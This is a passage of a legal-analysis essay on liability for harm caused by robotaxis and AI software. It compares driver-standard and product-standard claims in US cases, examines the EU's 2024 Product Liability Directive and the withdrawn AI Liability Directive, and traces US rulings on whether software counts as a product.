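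Jenifer Hanki's lawyers also pleaded both. On 16 February 2025 she was cycling in a marked bike lane in San Francisco when a passenger in a stationary Waymo opened a rear door in front of her. She hit the door and was thrown into a second Waymo that was moving into the lane. Bay Area Bicycle Law's *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025), filed that June, alleges that the first car had stopped in a no-stopping zone to let its passengers out, and that "Safe Exit", Waymo's system for warning passengers about approaching cyclists, did not alert the person who opened the door.

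Hanki's suit shows how the same facts can support either theory. A jury could ask whether a careful taxi driver would have let passengers out beside a bike lane at that spot, or whether Safe Exit was defective. The complaint also claims battery and intentional infliction of emotional distress, on the theory that Waymo was substantially certain its cars would injure cyclists in this way. Those claims are ambitious, and their main purpose may be to support punitive damages. She also complains that the passengers left without giving their names and that Waymo did not identify them. A human taxi driver would have been there to ask. As of October 2026, Hanki had proved none of her allegations, according to Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits*.

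An injured passenger's claim may never reach a jury. Gino Wilkins, a Cruise employee, was hurt while riding in one of its cars as an off-duty customer. He sued Cruise and two GM companies for negligence, product liability and breach of warranty. On 14 July 2026 the California Court of Appeal sent the whole dispute to private arbitration because Wilkins had accepted the terms of service in Cruise's app. LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement* (2026) reports that the terms filled about 31 phone screens and that the arbitration section began on the twelfth. The court thought the notice was clear enough. Cruise stopped carrying customers in October 2023, so at least two years and eight months passed between Wilkins's injury and the ruling on where he could bring his claim.

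*Wilkins v. Cruise* is a published appeal ruling, so California's trial courts must follow it, but it concerns contracts formed on a phone and does not address the standard for the driving. Waymo's terms also require arbitration. In *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, the plaintiffs' lawyer Cowan (2026) considers the clause enforceable against account holders but uncertain for their guests. He advises that pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers without a Waymo account can sue in court, which suggests that a pedestrian with an account might face a dispute over whether the clause applies.

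### One left turn under two standards

Suppose an empty Waymo is waiting at a green light to turn left. A motorcyclist 60 metres away is coming towards it at 38 miles an hour in a 35 zone. He will reach the junction in about three and a half seconds, but the car needs four and a half to clear his lane. The software has estimated his speed at only 27 miles an hour, which would leave five seconds, so the car turns and the crash breaks his pelvis.

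If the court judges the car as it would a human driver, the motorcyclist has to prove that a reasonably careful driver would not have turned. Drivers turning left must give way to oncoming traffic that is close enough to be a hazard, so a video and an expert in crash reconstruction would probably be enough. He would not have to explain why the car misjudged the gap. Waymo would argue that he was speeding, which might reduce his award somewhat, but even at the legal limit he would have arrived in under four seconds. Waymo's good record elsewhere would not excuse the turn, just as a clean record would not excuse a human driver.

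If the court judges the car as a product, the plaintiff has to prove a defect. A badly aligned sensor on that particular car would be a manufacturing defect. But if every Waymo would have made the same mistake, he has to challenge the design. In most states that means proposing an alternative, such as software that waits for a longer gap when it is unsure of a motorcycle's speed, which requires software experts and Waymo's internal test data. Waymo could answer that more hesitant cars would block junctions and get hit from behind.

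California's product law is more favorable to him in one respect. Once he shows that the design caused his injury, Waymo has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California, like Florida, also has the simpler test of what an ordinary consumer would expect. Most people would expect a car not to turn into a motorcycle, so this test could work almost like the driver standard. But in *Harcourt v. Tesla*, a California appeal court held in March 2026 that the test did not apply to a crash involving a Model X. According to Notice Registry, the judges reasoned that ordinary consumers had too little experience of the car's novel systems to form expectations about them. The case did not concern automated driving, but Waymo's lawyers would surely cite it.

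Cowan recommends another kind of negligence claim, based on the company's conduct. Waymo might have been careless in testing the software, in supervising the staff who assist its cars remotely, or in ignoring earlier incidents. Cowan considers product claims narrower and harder to prove. But the motorcyclist would still have to show that Waymo knew, or should have known, that its software misjudged motorcycles, and the evidence is in Waymo's files. So a negligence claim against a robotaxi company is cheaper if the court will judge the turn itself than if the motorcyclist has to prove that the company was careless.

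The driver standard also leaves open Smith's question of whether to compare the car with a careful human or with another automated system. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who was crossing a road in a school zone in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under six before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. If an attentive human would have hit the child harder, Waymo might win under a human standard. A lawyer for the child could reply that a careful human would have been driving more slowly outside a school at 8:30 in the morning, or that a better system would have stopped completely.

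No American court appears to have decided whether the driver standard or the product standard applies to a car with nobody at the wheel. Waymo began running such cars near Phoenix in late 2017, so the delay in setting a precedent has passed nine years. The federal truck bill, which stalled in 2026, would have moved trucks towards the driver standard. In robotaxi cases, lawyers plead both standards while they wait for a court to choose.

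### How few claims reach a lawyer

Waymo's safety record is one reason for the lack of rulings. In December 2024 Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re published a study of liability insurance claims covering 25.3 million driverless miles. They compared Waymo's claims with a benchmark for human drivers, based on Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving and adjusted for the areas where Waymo operates. Human drivers would be expected to have 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance. Waymo had nine and two, or 88% and 92% fewer.

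Claims are a useful measure because they count harm that the car's side may have to pay for and leave out most crashes like the one in Phoenix. But Waymo supplied the data, and its employees co-wrote the study. The injury figure is also based on only two claims, both still open when the study appeared. A few more would have changed the percentage noticeably, but not the overall finding.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a later study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. The study covered about 50 million Waymo miles in four cities and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer. The gap is smaller than in the earlier insurance study, partly because crash counts include those that other drivers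 caused. Waymo also publishes its own comparison, which uses airbag deployments and several levels of injury, according to its January 2026 filing to the California commission. Fortune reported in November 2026 that this comparison covered more than 270 million miles up to June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers.

If the injury claim rate in the insurance study had held over those 270 million miles, Waymo would have faced about 21 claims. The actual number could easily be several times higher or lower, because the estimate is based on two claims. So few injury claims reach trial that about 21 would not be expected to produce even one verdict, let alone an appeal.

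If a court chose the product standard, this safety record could be Waymo's best evidence that its software's benefits outweigh its risks. DK Law, a firm that represents crash victims, accepts that Waymo is statistically safer but says an average doesn't help the person "lying on the pavement".

### Whether fast settlement is good for victims

| Case | Human at the wheel | Position in December 2026 | Claim delay |
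|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, December 2017 | Yes | Settled, terms secret | Under 6 months |
| Herzberg, March 2018 | Yes | Settled, terms secret | 11 days |
| Cruise pedestrian, October 2023 | No | Settled for $8 million to $12 million | Under 7½ months |
| Hanki, February 2025 | No | No reported judgment or settlement | More than 21 months |

The fastest of the Tesla cases took three and a half years. One explanation for the difference is that there is little doubt about who is liable in fleet crashes. The company owns the car, runs the software, carries the insurance and has video of the crash, and it can't blame a customer for looking at a phone. Both sides can roughly predict what a jury would do, so they settle. If this is right, the lack of precedent does victims very little harm.

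The Cruise pedestrian's case fits this explanation well, though Cruise also wanted to win back its permits. The others fit less well. The Uber and GM cars each had a human inside, so the victims had familiar claims. Nilsson's facts were disputed and the accident report favoured GM, yet GM settled with him. Perhaps the claim was too small to be worth fighting, or GM didn't want a ruling on whether a car can drive negligently. The facts of Hanki's case are also disputed, since a passenger opened the door, and she is still waiting. The companies seem to pay quickly when the facts are clear or the stakes are low, as most defendants do.

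Settlements also disadvantage people who were not party to them. Cowan warns that the decisive evidence is digital and held by a company with strong reasons to limit disclosure, so each new victim's lawyer has to fight for it again. The Cruise evidence became public mainly because of regulators. A judge at the utilities commission ordered the company to file its lawyers' investigation report, which Cruise then released. No comparable disclosure followed Nilsson's crash. Regulators' involvement does not always make information public, either. Hawkins reports in *Waymo wins bid to keep some of its robotaxi safety details secret* that in 2022 a California court let Waymo keep secret some of the safety information it had given the DMV.

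Settlement has probably served the most badly injured people well. A woman in hospital is better off with $8 million within months than with a precedent-setting judgment after seven years. The lack of a settled legal rule hurts people with moderate injuries and disputed facts. A claim for $30,000, the median negligence award in Smith's data, can pay for a lawyer and a video of a bad left turn, but not for a team of software experts. Until a court decides whether the motorcyclist needs the experts or only the video, Waymo can bargain as though he needs the experts.

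## Two EU proposals of 2022: one became law, one was withdrawn

The European Union tried to settle by legislation the kind of dispute over proof that now affects robotaxi claims in California. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed two directives. A directive sets rules that every member state must write into its national law by a fixed date. The new Product Liability Directive was to make companies strictly liable for defective software, as they already were for defective physical goods such as kettles. The AI Liability Directive was to help people suing for negligence over harm caused by an AI system.

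The European Commission proposed both directives on the same day in 2022, for much the same reason. The Product Liability Directive became law in October 2024, and the Commission formally withdrew the AI Liability Directive a year later.

### The rules of 1985

Europe's strict liability for defective products goes back to a directive of 25 July 1985. The victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The directive defined a product as any movable and expressly added electricity, but it did not mention software.

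If a washing machine flooded a kitchen because of a fault in its control program, the machine was clearly a defective product. A program bought on its own was a harder case, because many legal systems treat movable property as physical objects. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on a related question in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. It did not need to decide whether a program that controls a device, such as a boiler, is more like advice or a physical product.

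The old directive also suited software poorly because a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. That rule is reasonable for a kettle, which the maker does not change after sale, but a thermostat may receive new software every month and become dangerous in its third year. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2022), the old rules left it unclear who would be liable for faulty updates and faulty machine learning algorithms.

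The damage also had to be at least €500, according to the legal news site JD Supra, and a member state could cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries at €70 million or more.

### What counts as a product and as harm

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) adds software to the definition of a product, whether it is on a disk, on a phone or on a remote server accessed through a browser. The developer of a program counts as its manufacturer, as does the provider of an AI system.

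The new rules exclude free and open-source software unless someone developed or supplied it as part of a business. A company that builds a hobbyist's code into its own product is liable for defects in that code. An app that costs nothing but collects personal data for advertising counts as commercial, so the rules cover it.

The directive also excludes information, so e-books, media files and bare source code are not products. This exclusion will probably cause trouble over chatbots. Suppose a chatbot tells a man to clean his bathroom with a mixture of bleach and acid, and the chlorine injures him. His lawyer would argue that a defective AI system caused the injury, while the company would call the chatbot's answer bad advice, like the horseradish column. The directive's preamble supports the lawyer's argument, because it names AI systems as products and holds manufacturers liable for products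 that can develop unexpected behaviour, but no court has ruled on the point. Kroet (2025), in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*, reported that a study by the European Parliament's research service pointed to problems if models such as ChatGPT and Claude fall outside the directive.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death and injury, which now expressly includes psychological harm that a doctor has recognised and certified and that affects the victim's general health. They can also claim for damage to property other than the defective product itself and, for the first time, for the destruction or corruption of data. The directive removes the €500 threshold and the optional cap.

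The directive treats property and data slightly differently. It covers a laptop used both for work and at home, but not files used for both, because the drafters were worried about too many lawsuits over lost business data.

Pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the Product Liability Directive, though national law may provide compensation for them under other rules. A person whose AI agent books the wrong flight therefore cannot claim for the loss under the directive.

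### Updates, evidence and presumptions

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. A warning does not cure a defect, and courts have to allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration. A European court applying these rules to the Key Largo crash could not have dismissed the claim merely because George McGee was reaching for his phone. Tesla would also have owed the victims all of the compensation instead of only its 33% share. Under a rule carried over from 1985, a maker whose defective product helped to cause the harm owes the victim the whole amount and has to recover the careless driver's share from the driver. European awards are much smaller than American ones, but the victim bears less of the risk that the driver cannot pay.

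Makers can still argue that a defect arose after the sale, but not if it came from software, an update or a connected service within their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. A maker keeps control as long as it can send updates. The directive does not require companies to keep sending them, but a company that could have fixed a dangerous security hole and did not is liable for the resulting harm. It is not liable if it supplied a fix that the owner failed to install.

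The evidence rules bear on whether design cases over software would be merely expensive or unworkable, a question on which Smith disagrees with Abraham and Rabin. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. American litigants are used to broad disclosure, but in much of continental Europe a company has rarely had to hand over documents that help the other side. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new duty goes beyond its existing law.

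The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

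A broader presumption applies to complex cases. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. Claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to show this difficulty. Many European courts demand a high degree of probability, so the presumption substantially eases the burden of proof there. It might matter little in the United States, where civil claims generally need only be more likely than not. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

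The development risk defence could matter a good deal for AI. It frees a maker from liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. The company's own ignorance is not enough. An AI developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular output. A claimant could reply that everyone knew such systems sometimes behave unpredictably, and that the defect was the lack of a safeguard. The claimant's argument seems stronger, given the preamble's sentence on unexpected behaviour. Member states can also remove the defence for certain products. Finland has long excluded it altogether, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering.

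### A faulty update in Hanover

Suppose a tax adviser who works from home in Hanover buys a heating controller in January 2027. It uses AI to learn when she is out, and turns the boiler down at those times to save gas. In December 2028 the manufacturer sends an update that accidentally removes the minimum temperature. While she is away for a weekend during a hard frost, the controller turns the boiler off completely, and a pipe freezes and bursts.

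She can sue the manufacturer. If it is based in China, she can also sue the company that imported the controller into the EU. If neither she nor the shop can identify a responsible company in the EU, the shop becomes liable after a month.

The manufacturer may be able to prove that the controller had no defect when she bought it, but this no longer helps because its own update introduced the defect. Her lawyer would argue that a heating controller that lets a house freeze has obviously malfunctioned, so the court should presume a defect. Burst pipes are a typical result of heating failure in a frost, so the court should also presume that the defect caused the damage. If the manufacturer disputes what the controller did, she can ask for its logs and the update's test records, and a refusal would count against the company. The development risk defence would fail because heating engineers have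 long known that pipes can freeze. The manufacturer's best argument would be that it had sent a corrected version two days earlier and that she had carelessly failed to install it. The court could then reduce her award.

| Her loss | Amount | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Floors, walls and kitchen | €18,000 | Yes |
| Computer for both work and home | €900 | Yes |
| Recovering family photographs from its disk | €600 | Yes |
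| Recovering clients' files from the same disk | €700 | No, professional data |
| Desk that she used only for work | €1,500 | No, professional property |
| The controller | €250 | No, the defective product itself |

She should recover €19,500 of her €21,950. If her home insurer pays first, it can take over her claim and rely on the same presumptions. A German motor insurer that has paid a crash victim on a keeper's behalf could also rely on them when it pursues the maker of a defective car.

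The date of sale matters most in this example. If she had bought the same controller in November 2026, the 1985 rules would apply, and the manufacturer could argue that the defect did not exist when it sold the device. She would probably have to sue for negligence and prove that the company had tested the update carelessly, without the new directive's rules to help her get the test records.

### Twenty-seven national laws

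Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the Product Liability Directive on 23 October 2024. It came into force on 8 December 2024, and the states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Under the published text, neither the new directive nor the old one covered products first sold on 9 December 2026, because the new one applied only to products sold after that day and the old one only to products sold before it. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing "9" to "8".

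The states have been slow. In June 2026 only about a third of them had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Reed Smith counted again by September:

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished (3) | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law (12) | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
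| First steps (7) | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress (5) | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's Bundestag has since passed the new act, on 8 October, and the government promulgated it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria was far behind, according to the same source. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and took comments until 12 November, but there was still no government bill on 4 December, five days before the deadline. With Germany, at least four states were ready in early December. Others on Reed Smith's list have probably passed their laws since September, but there appears to be no newer count of all 27.

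CMS's *Transposition Time* points out that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, although the United Kingdom has left the EU. A person in Belfast whose home is damaged by a faulty app should therefore have a strict liability claim that a person in London does not have under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

Missing the deadline affects victims, because a directive binds governments and a private person generally can't rely on it directly against a company. An Austrian court will have to interpret Austria's existing 1988 act in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. It could perhaps read "movable" to include software, but it would have much more trouble adding a presumption of defect or removing the defence for faults that arise after a sale. A victim who loses for this reason may be able to claim compensation from the state, but that process is slow.

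It is not unusual for governments to be late with a directive. The Commission's first step against a late government is a letter that gives it two months to reply. In September 2026 it sent such letters to 18 countries over a single set of electricity rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

The national laws will not be identical either, even though the directive forbids states to be stricter or more lenient than its text except where it gives them a choice. Finland and Sweden have drafted an easier test than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption in complex cases. Denmark wants to keep its own rule for distributors. Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits these differences.

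### Older products

Products that went on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules. A claim generally expires ten years after the maker first put the particular item on the market, so the owner of a car sold in early December 2026 could still bring a claim under the old directive in 2036. Cars, boilers and door locks last a long time, and the old rules work worst for those that receive software updates. In the first few years after the deadline, most connected devices in European homes will be older products.

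The date a product reached the market is harder to fix for a chatbot or another online service, because it is not a physical object that leaves a factory. A service that opened in 2023 probably reached the market that year, but the directive treats a product as new after a "substantial modification". Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, this means a change in the product's performance, purpose or type that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee and that adds to the danger. An update can qualify, and the preamble accepts that an AI system's continuous learning can too. So a victim of an older chatbot will want to show that the company substantially modified it after 8 December 2026, and the company will say that it made only routine improvements. Monthly security fixes would leave the service under the old rules, but replacing the model with a far more capable one might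 bring it under the new ones.

### The AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive does not compensate companies, or people whose only loss is money or an unfair decision. They need a claim based on fault, which here means much the same as negligence. The European Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive* (2022) to help them, arguing that the complexity and opacity of AI could make it too expensive for victims to work out who was responsible and to prove it. The proposal covered harm to "any type of victim" and any type of damage. It would have made some claims easier to prove without creating new ones, and national law would still have decided which losses deserve compensation.

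Suppose an accountant in Lyon applies for forty jobs through a recruitment service whose software ranks the candidates, and she gets no interviews. Her career has two gaps, from when her children were born, and she suspects the software ranks her lower because of them. She has no injury, damaged property or lost data, so the Product Liability Directive doesn't apply. To win a fault claim against the service, she has to prove that it did something wrong, that this affected her ranking, and that the ranking caused her loss. The evidence on the first two points is on the service's computers.

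The AI Liability Directive would have helped the accountant prove her claim. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI safety, classes recruitment software as high-risk, so a court could have ordered the service to disclose evidence about its system if she showed that her claim was plausible. This could include evidence of how the service had tested the training data for bias. EU Law Analysis (2023) stresses that the court would have to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate. If the service refused, the court would presume that it had broken its duty of care. If a breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the ranking, the court would presume that it did. The accountant would still have to prove that the ranking caused her a loss, and the service could rebut the presumptions, for example by showing that the software ignored career gaps.

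The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gives recruitment software as an example, alongside an operator of delivery drones who ignores the instructions. The accountant's gain would have been smaller than this suggests, because EU discrimination law already requires an employer to justify itself once an applicant has established facts that point to discrimination. But she lacks a way to find such facts inside a piece of software, and an easier claim against the software's provider, which may not have been her prospective employer. The proposal would have helped with both.

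Many people thought the proposed AI Liability Directive was too weak. In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The Commission received 233 responses to its public consultation, in which most businesses called strict liability disproportionate, and it postponed the idea to a later review. On the day of the proposal, the European consumer organisation BEUC complained in *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022) that the new rules did too little for consumers harmed by AI services, who would still have to prove that somebody was at fault.

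### Three years to withdrawal

| Date | Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2022 | Proposed | Proposed |
| March 2024 | Parliament approves the text | On hold until the AI Act passes |
| October 2024 | Adopted | Member states' comments published |
| 11 February 2025 | In force | Commission announces withdrawal |
| 6 October 2025 | In force | Formally withdrawn |
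| 9 December 2026 | Applies to new products | None |

The AI Liability Directive took its definitions and many of its duties from the AI Act, so Parliament suspended work on it until that law was ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a running history of the proposal, the Commission sent an updated version in July 2024. In September a study for Parliament recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and software, and replacing it with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state.

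Members of Parliament were divided over whether the EU should harmonise this part of the law. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat in charge of the proposal, argued that companies already faced 27 different liability laws. But Stieffatre reported in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that Voss was prepared to drop the proposal if it added no value.

In its work programme of 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and that it would consider a new proposal or a different approach, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*. Neither Parliament nor the Council had yet voted on the directive. Voss's draft report was not due until June, and the full Parliament expected to vote in early 2026. A justice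 official attributed the withdrawal to the difficulty of the file, while the directive's supporters in Parliament blamed pressure from the technology industry, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

A week later the Internal Market Committee voted to keep working on the proposal, although the member drafting its opinion strongly opposed it. Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", Kroet reported, but his party colleague Andreas Schwab preferred to see how the AI Act worked and look again in two years. By May the committee agreed with Schwab, and its opinion described the directive as "premature and unnecessary".

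The Commission published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025. Parliament could have asked the Court of Justice to annul it, but on 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee voted 20 to 2 against doing so, with one abstention (European Parliament, *Minutes*, 2025). Members were more divided than the vote suggests. Centre-right opposition decided the outcome, and progressive members gave up the challenge to protect their chances in a different lawsuit, according to *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

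### Whether the withdrawal was a mistake

Industry groups argued that the revised Product Liability Directive already dealt with liability. It covers the burst pipe in Hanover but not the accountant in Lyon, because the Commission designed the two directives for different claims. The argument from the AI Act is also weak, because that law can lead to heavy fines but gives victims no general right to compensation.

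The Internal Market Committee had better arguments. It objected that the Commission's impact assessment rested on hypothetical scenarios, and it feared extra litigation against small firms, some of it funded by outside investors, according to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*. The Commission had estimated that the directive would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the EU's AI market in 2025, mainly by reducing uncertainty, but that figure is hard to test. A later delay to the AI Act has also strengthened the critics' case. The directive's presumption of causation would have worked best where a company had broken a duty under that Act, and the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The directive would therefore have had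 little effect so far, even if it had passed on schedule.

Supporters of the proposal answer that uncertainty is also harmful. The Commission predicted in 2022 that, without the proposal, national courts would adapt their rules case by case and companies would be unable to predict or insure their exposure. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor who studied the question for Parliament in 2025, found the existing rules inadequate for AI and urged the Commission to strengthen the proposal instead of dropping it, according to CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*.

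The withdrawal probably hurt victims of software agents more than victims of autonomous vehicles. An agent that trades, makes bookings or screens applicants mostly causes financial loss or unfair decisions, which the directive that became law doesn't cover. But the AI Liability Directive could only have eased claims that national law already recognised. French law can compensate purely financial loss caused by someone else's carelessness, so a small French firm that lost money through another party's badly run AI agent would have found its case easier to prove. German law usually doesn't compensate such losses unless the parties had a contract or a special rule applies, so a similar German firm would mostly still have had no case.

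The dispute returned to Parliament in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members called for a new AI liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The charger is a poor example because the Product Liability Directive covers it, and also covers software that injures someone. The centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that Europe had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Neither side addressed the claims that the withdrawn 2022 proposal would have helped.

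### Why only one passed

The Product Liability Directive changed an existing EU law. All member states had accepted strict liability for products decades earlier, so none had to be persuaded of the principle. The AI Liability Directive would have affected national rules on fault, which differ from country to country and are much older than the EU. The Commission said in the proposal that long legal traditions make member states reluctant to reform private law together.

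Timing also mattered. Work on the AI Liability Directive stopped while the AI Act went through, and by the time it resumed, the Commission had begun to cut regulation in the name of competitiveness. The Product Liability Directive had also passed by then, so opponents could cite it as a reason not to pass anything more. If the AI Liability Directive had come to a vote in 2023, it might well have survived. But we can't tell from a single pair of proposals which of these causes mattered most.

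The Product Liability Directive took just over two years to pass. Its application delay, from adoption to the first products it covers, is also a little over two years in the states that are ready, and longer in those that are late, such as Austria. Its statute delay depends on the technology. Shops were already selling programs for home computers in 1985, so Europeans waited more than 41 years for a law that plainly treats such programs as products. For chatbots, the wait was about four years if counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The EU still has no AI-specific liability rule for financial loss or discrimination.

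From 9 December, a German lawyer will be able to tell the owner of a flooded house whom to sue and what the court will presume. The lawyer will be less sure how much safety the public is entitled to expect from a machine that learns, or when proof counts as excessively difficult. The directive requires member states to publish final appeal judgments and the Commission to collect them in a public database, so courts' answers to these questions should be easier to find than the terms of an American settlement. The first judgments will come only after a product has been sold and caused harm, and the resulting lawsuit has gone through an appeal.

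## American courts: is software a product?

The EU made software a product by directive. In the United States, whether software is a product depends mainly on state law, and many states have never defined "product" in a statute, so judges have had to decide. As early as 1990, *Software Product Liability*, an article in a Berkeley law journal, opened with the question of whether software is a good or a service.

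If a phone app tells a diabetic man to inject ten times too much insulin, his claim against the developer depends on whether the app is a product, a service or a publication. If it is a product, he can sue over the defect without proving carelessness. If it is a service, he has to prove carelessness, as he would against a nurse who misread a chart. If it is a publication, free speech principles may defeat his claim even if the developer was careless, as they may when a textbook has a misprint. In 1988, an American nursing student who injured herself by following a textbook remedy lost her case against the publisher for this reason.

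Classifying software as a product matters less than people often assume, because most software claims are design claims, which resemble negligence claims. But in California, the classification can shift the burden of proof to the maker. It also extends liability to parts suppliers, and it can stop a maker from using its terms of use to avoid liability for injuries.

### A mushroom guide and a definition

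In 1988 two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked and checked against *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They sued the book's American publisher, which had bought copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text. On 12 July 1991 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for the publisher in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*.

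Judge Joseph Sneed distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas, which are not. He reasoned that strict liability makes sense for tyres and water heaters because the maker can spread the cost of injuries, but that strict liability for words would frighten people out of writing. The readers proposed limiting strict liability for books to guides for dangerous activities, but Sneed thought nobody could draw that line because ideas are so often linked to action. He also rejected the negligence claim because a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts.

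The readers' best argument was that several courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products. Sneed answered that a pilot uses a chart as a tool, like a compass, whereas the mushroom book was more like a book about using a compass. He added that software "that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be another such tool. The remark is not binding because the case did not involve software, but lawyers have quoted it ever since.

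Mintz, in *Strict Liability for Commercial Intellect*, criticized the line between tool and idea, calling it artificial to separate a program from the disk that carries it, or a recipe from the cookbook. A program is harder to divide into tool and idea than a book because its text makes a machine do something. The insulin app, for example, both gives advice, like the mushroom guide, and performs a calculation, like a compass.

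The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, addressed the question next. It publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which have no force until a court adopts them. The second *Restatement of Torts* had applied strict liability to products in 1965 and listed examples, such as cars and chairs, but did not define the term. The third, in 1998, defined a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things count if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way. Electricity, for example, usually becomes a product when it passes through the customer's meter. The definition excludes all services.

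The definition does not mention software, but it gave judges a test they could apply to software by analogy. A California appeal court could have applied it in 2014, in the case of a woman who had gone blind after taking a drug. The pharmacy's software had cut the most serious warning from her leaflet. The software company argued that information is not a product. The woman replied that her claim was about the program, not the information. The court let her claim continue but said it was too early to decide whether the software was a product.

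### Apps and their features

Online companies have a further defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating them as the publisher of what their users post. The parents of two boys who died in a high-speed car crash in 2017 had to overcome this defence when they sued the maker of Snapchat, a photo-messaging app. A Snapchat filter let users display their speed on a photo, and the parents said the company knew that young drivers believed the app would reward them for reaching 100 miles an hour.

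The trial judge dismissed the case, but on 4 May 2021 the parents won their appeal to the Ninth Circuit in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The judges held that the claim treated Snap as the designer of a product, not as a publisher, because Snap could have met its duty without changing anything its users posted. The ruling binds federal trial courts in the western states, but only on Section 230. The judges called Snapchat a product without having to decide whether product liability law applied to it. Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet cases, criticised the decision in *The Ninth Circuit’s Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat’s Speed Filter* (2021).

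Lawyers soon used the same approach against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, claiming that the companies had designed their platforms to addict children. The federal cases went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. Both sides wanted her to rule on whole platforms. She refused, and instead analysed each disputed feature in a decision published on 14 November 2023 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023).

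Gonzalez Rogers first excluded from the case the features that federal law protected. Section 230 barred the product claims about recommendation algorithms, because choosing what to show is publishing. The First Amendment's protection of speech barred a claim about the timing of notifications. The remaining features included weak age checks, poor parental controls and obstacles to deleting an account.

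She then considered whether what remained was a product. She rejected the argument that the platforms were tangible because they make phones buzz, since the phone does the buzzing. She was also unpersuaded by the fact that the companies employ "product managers". But she accepted that some features resembled physical goods in how people use them, such as parental controls, which have long existed on household devices.

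Her ruling also shows how much the answer depends on the state. The parties agreed that Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia do not allow strict product liability claims, and Ohio's statute limits products to tangible things. The families' strict liability claims failed in those states before she considered any individual feature.

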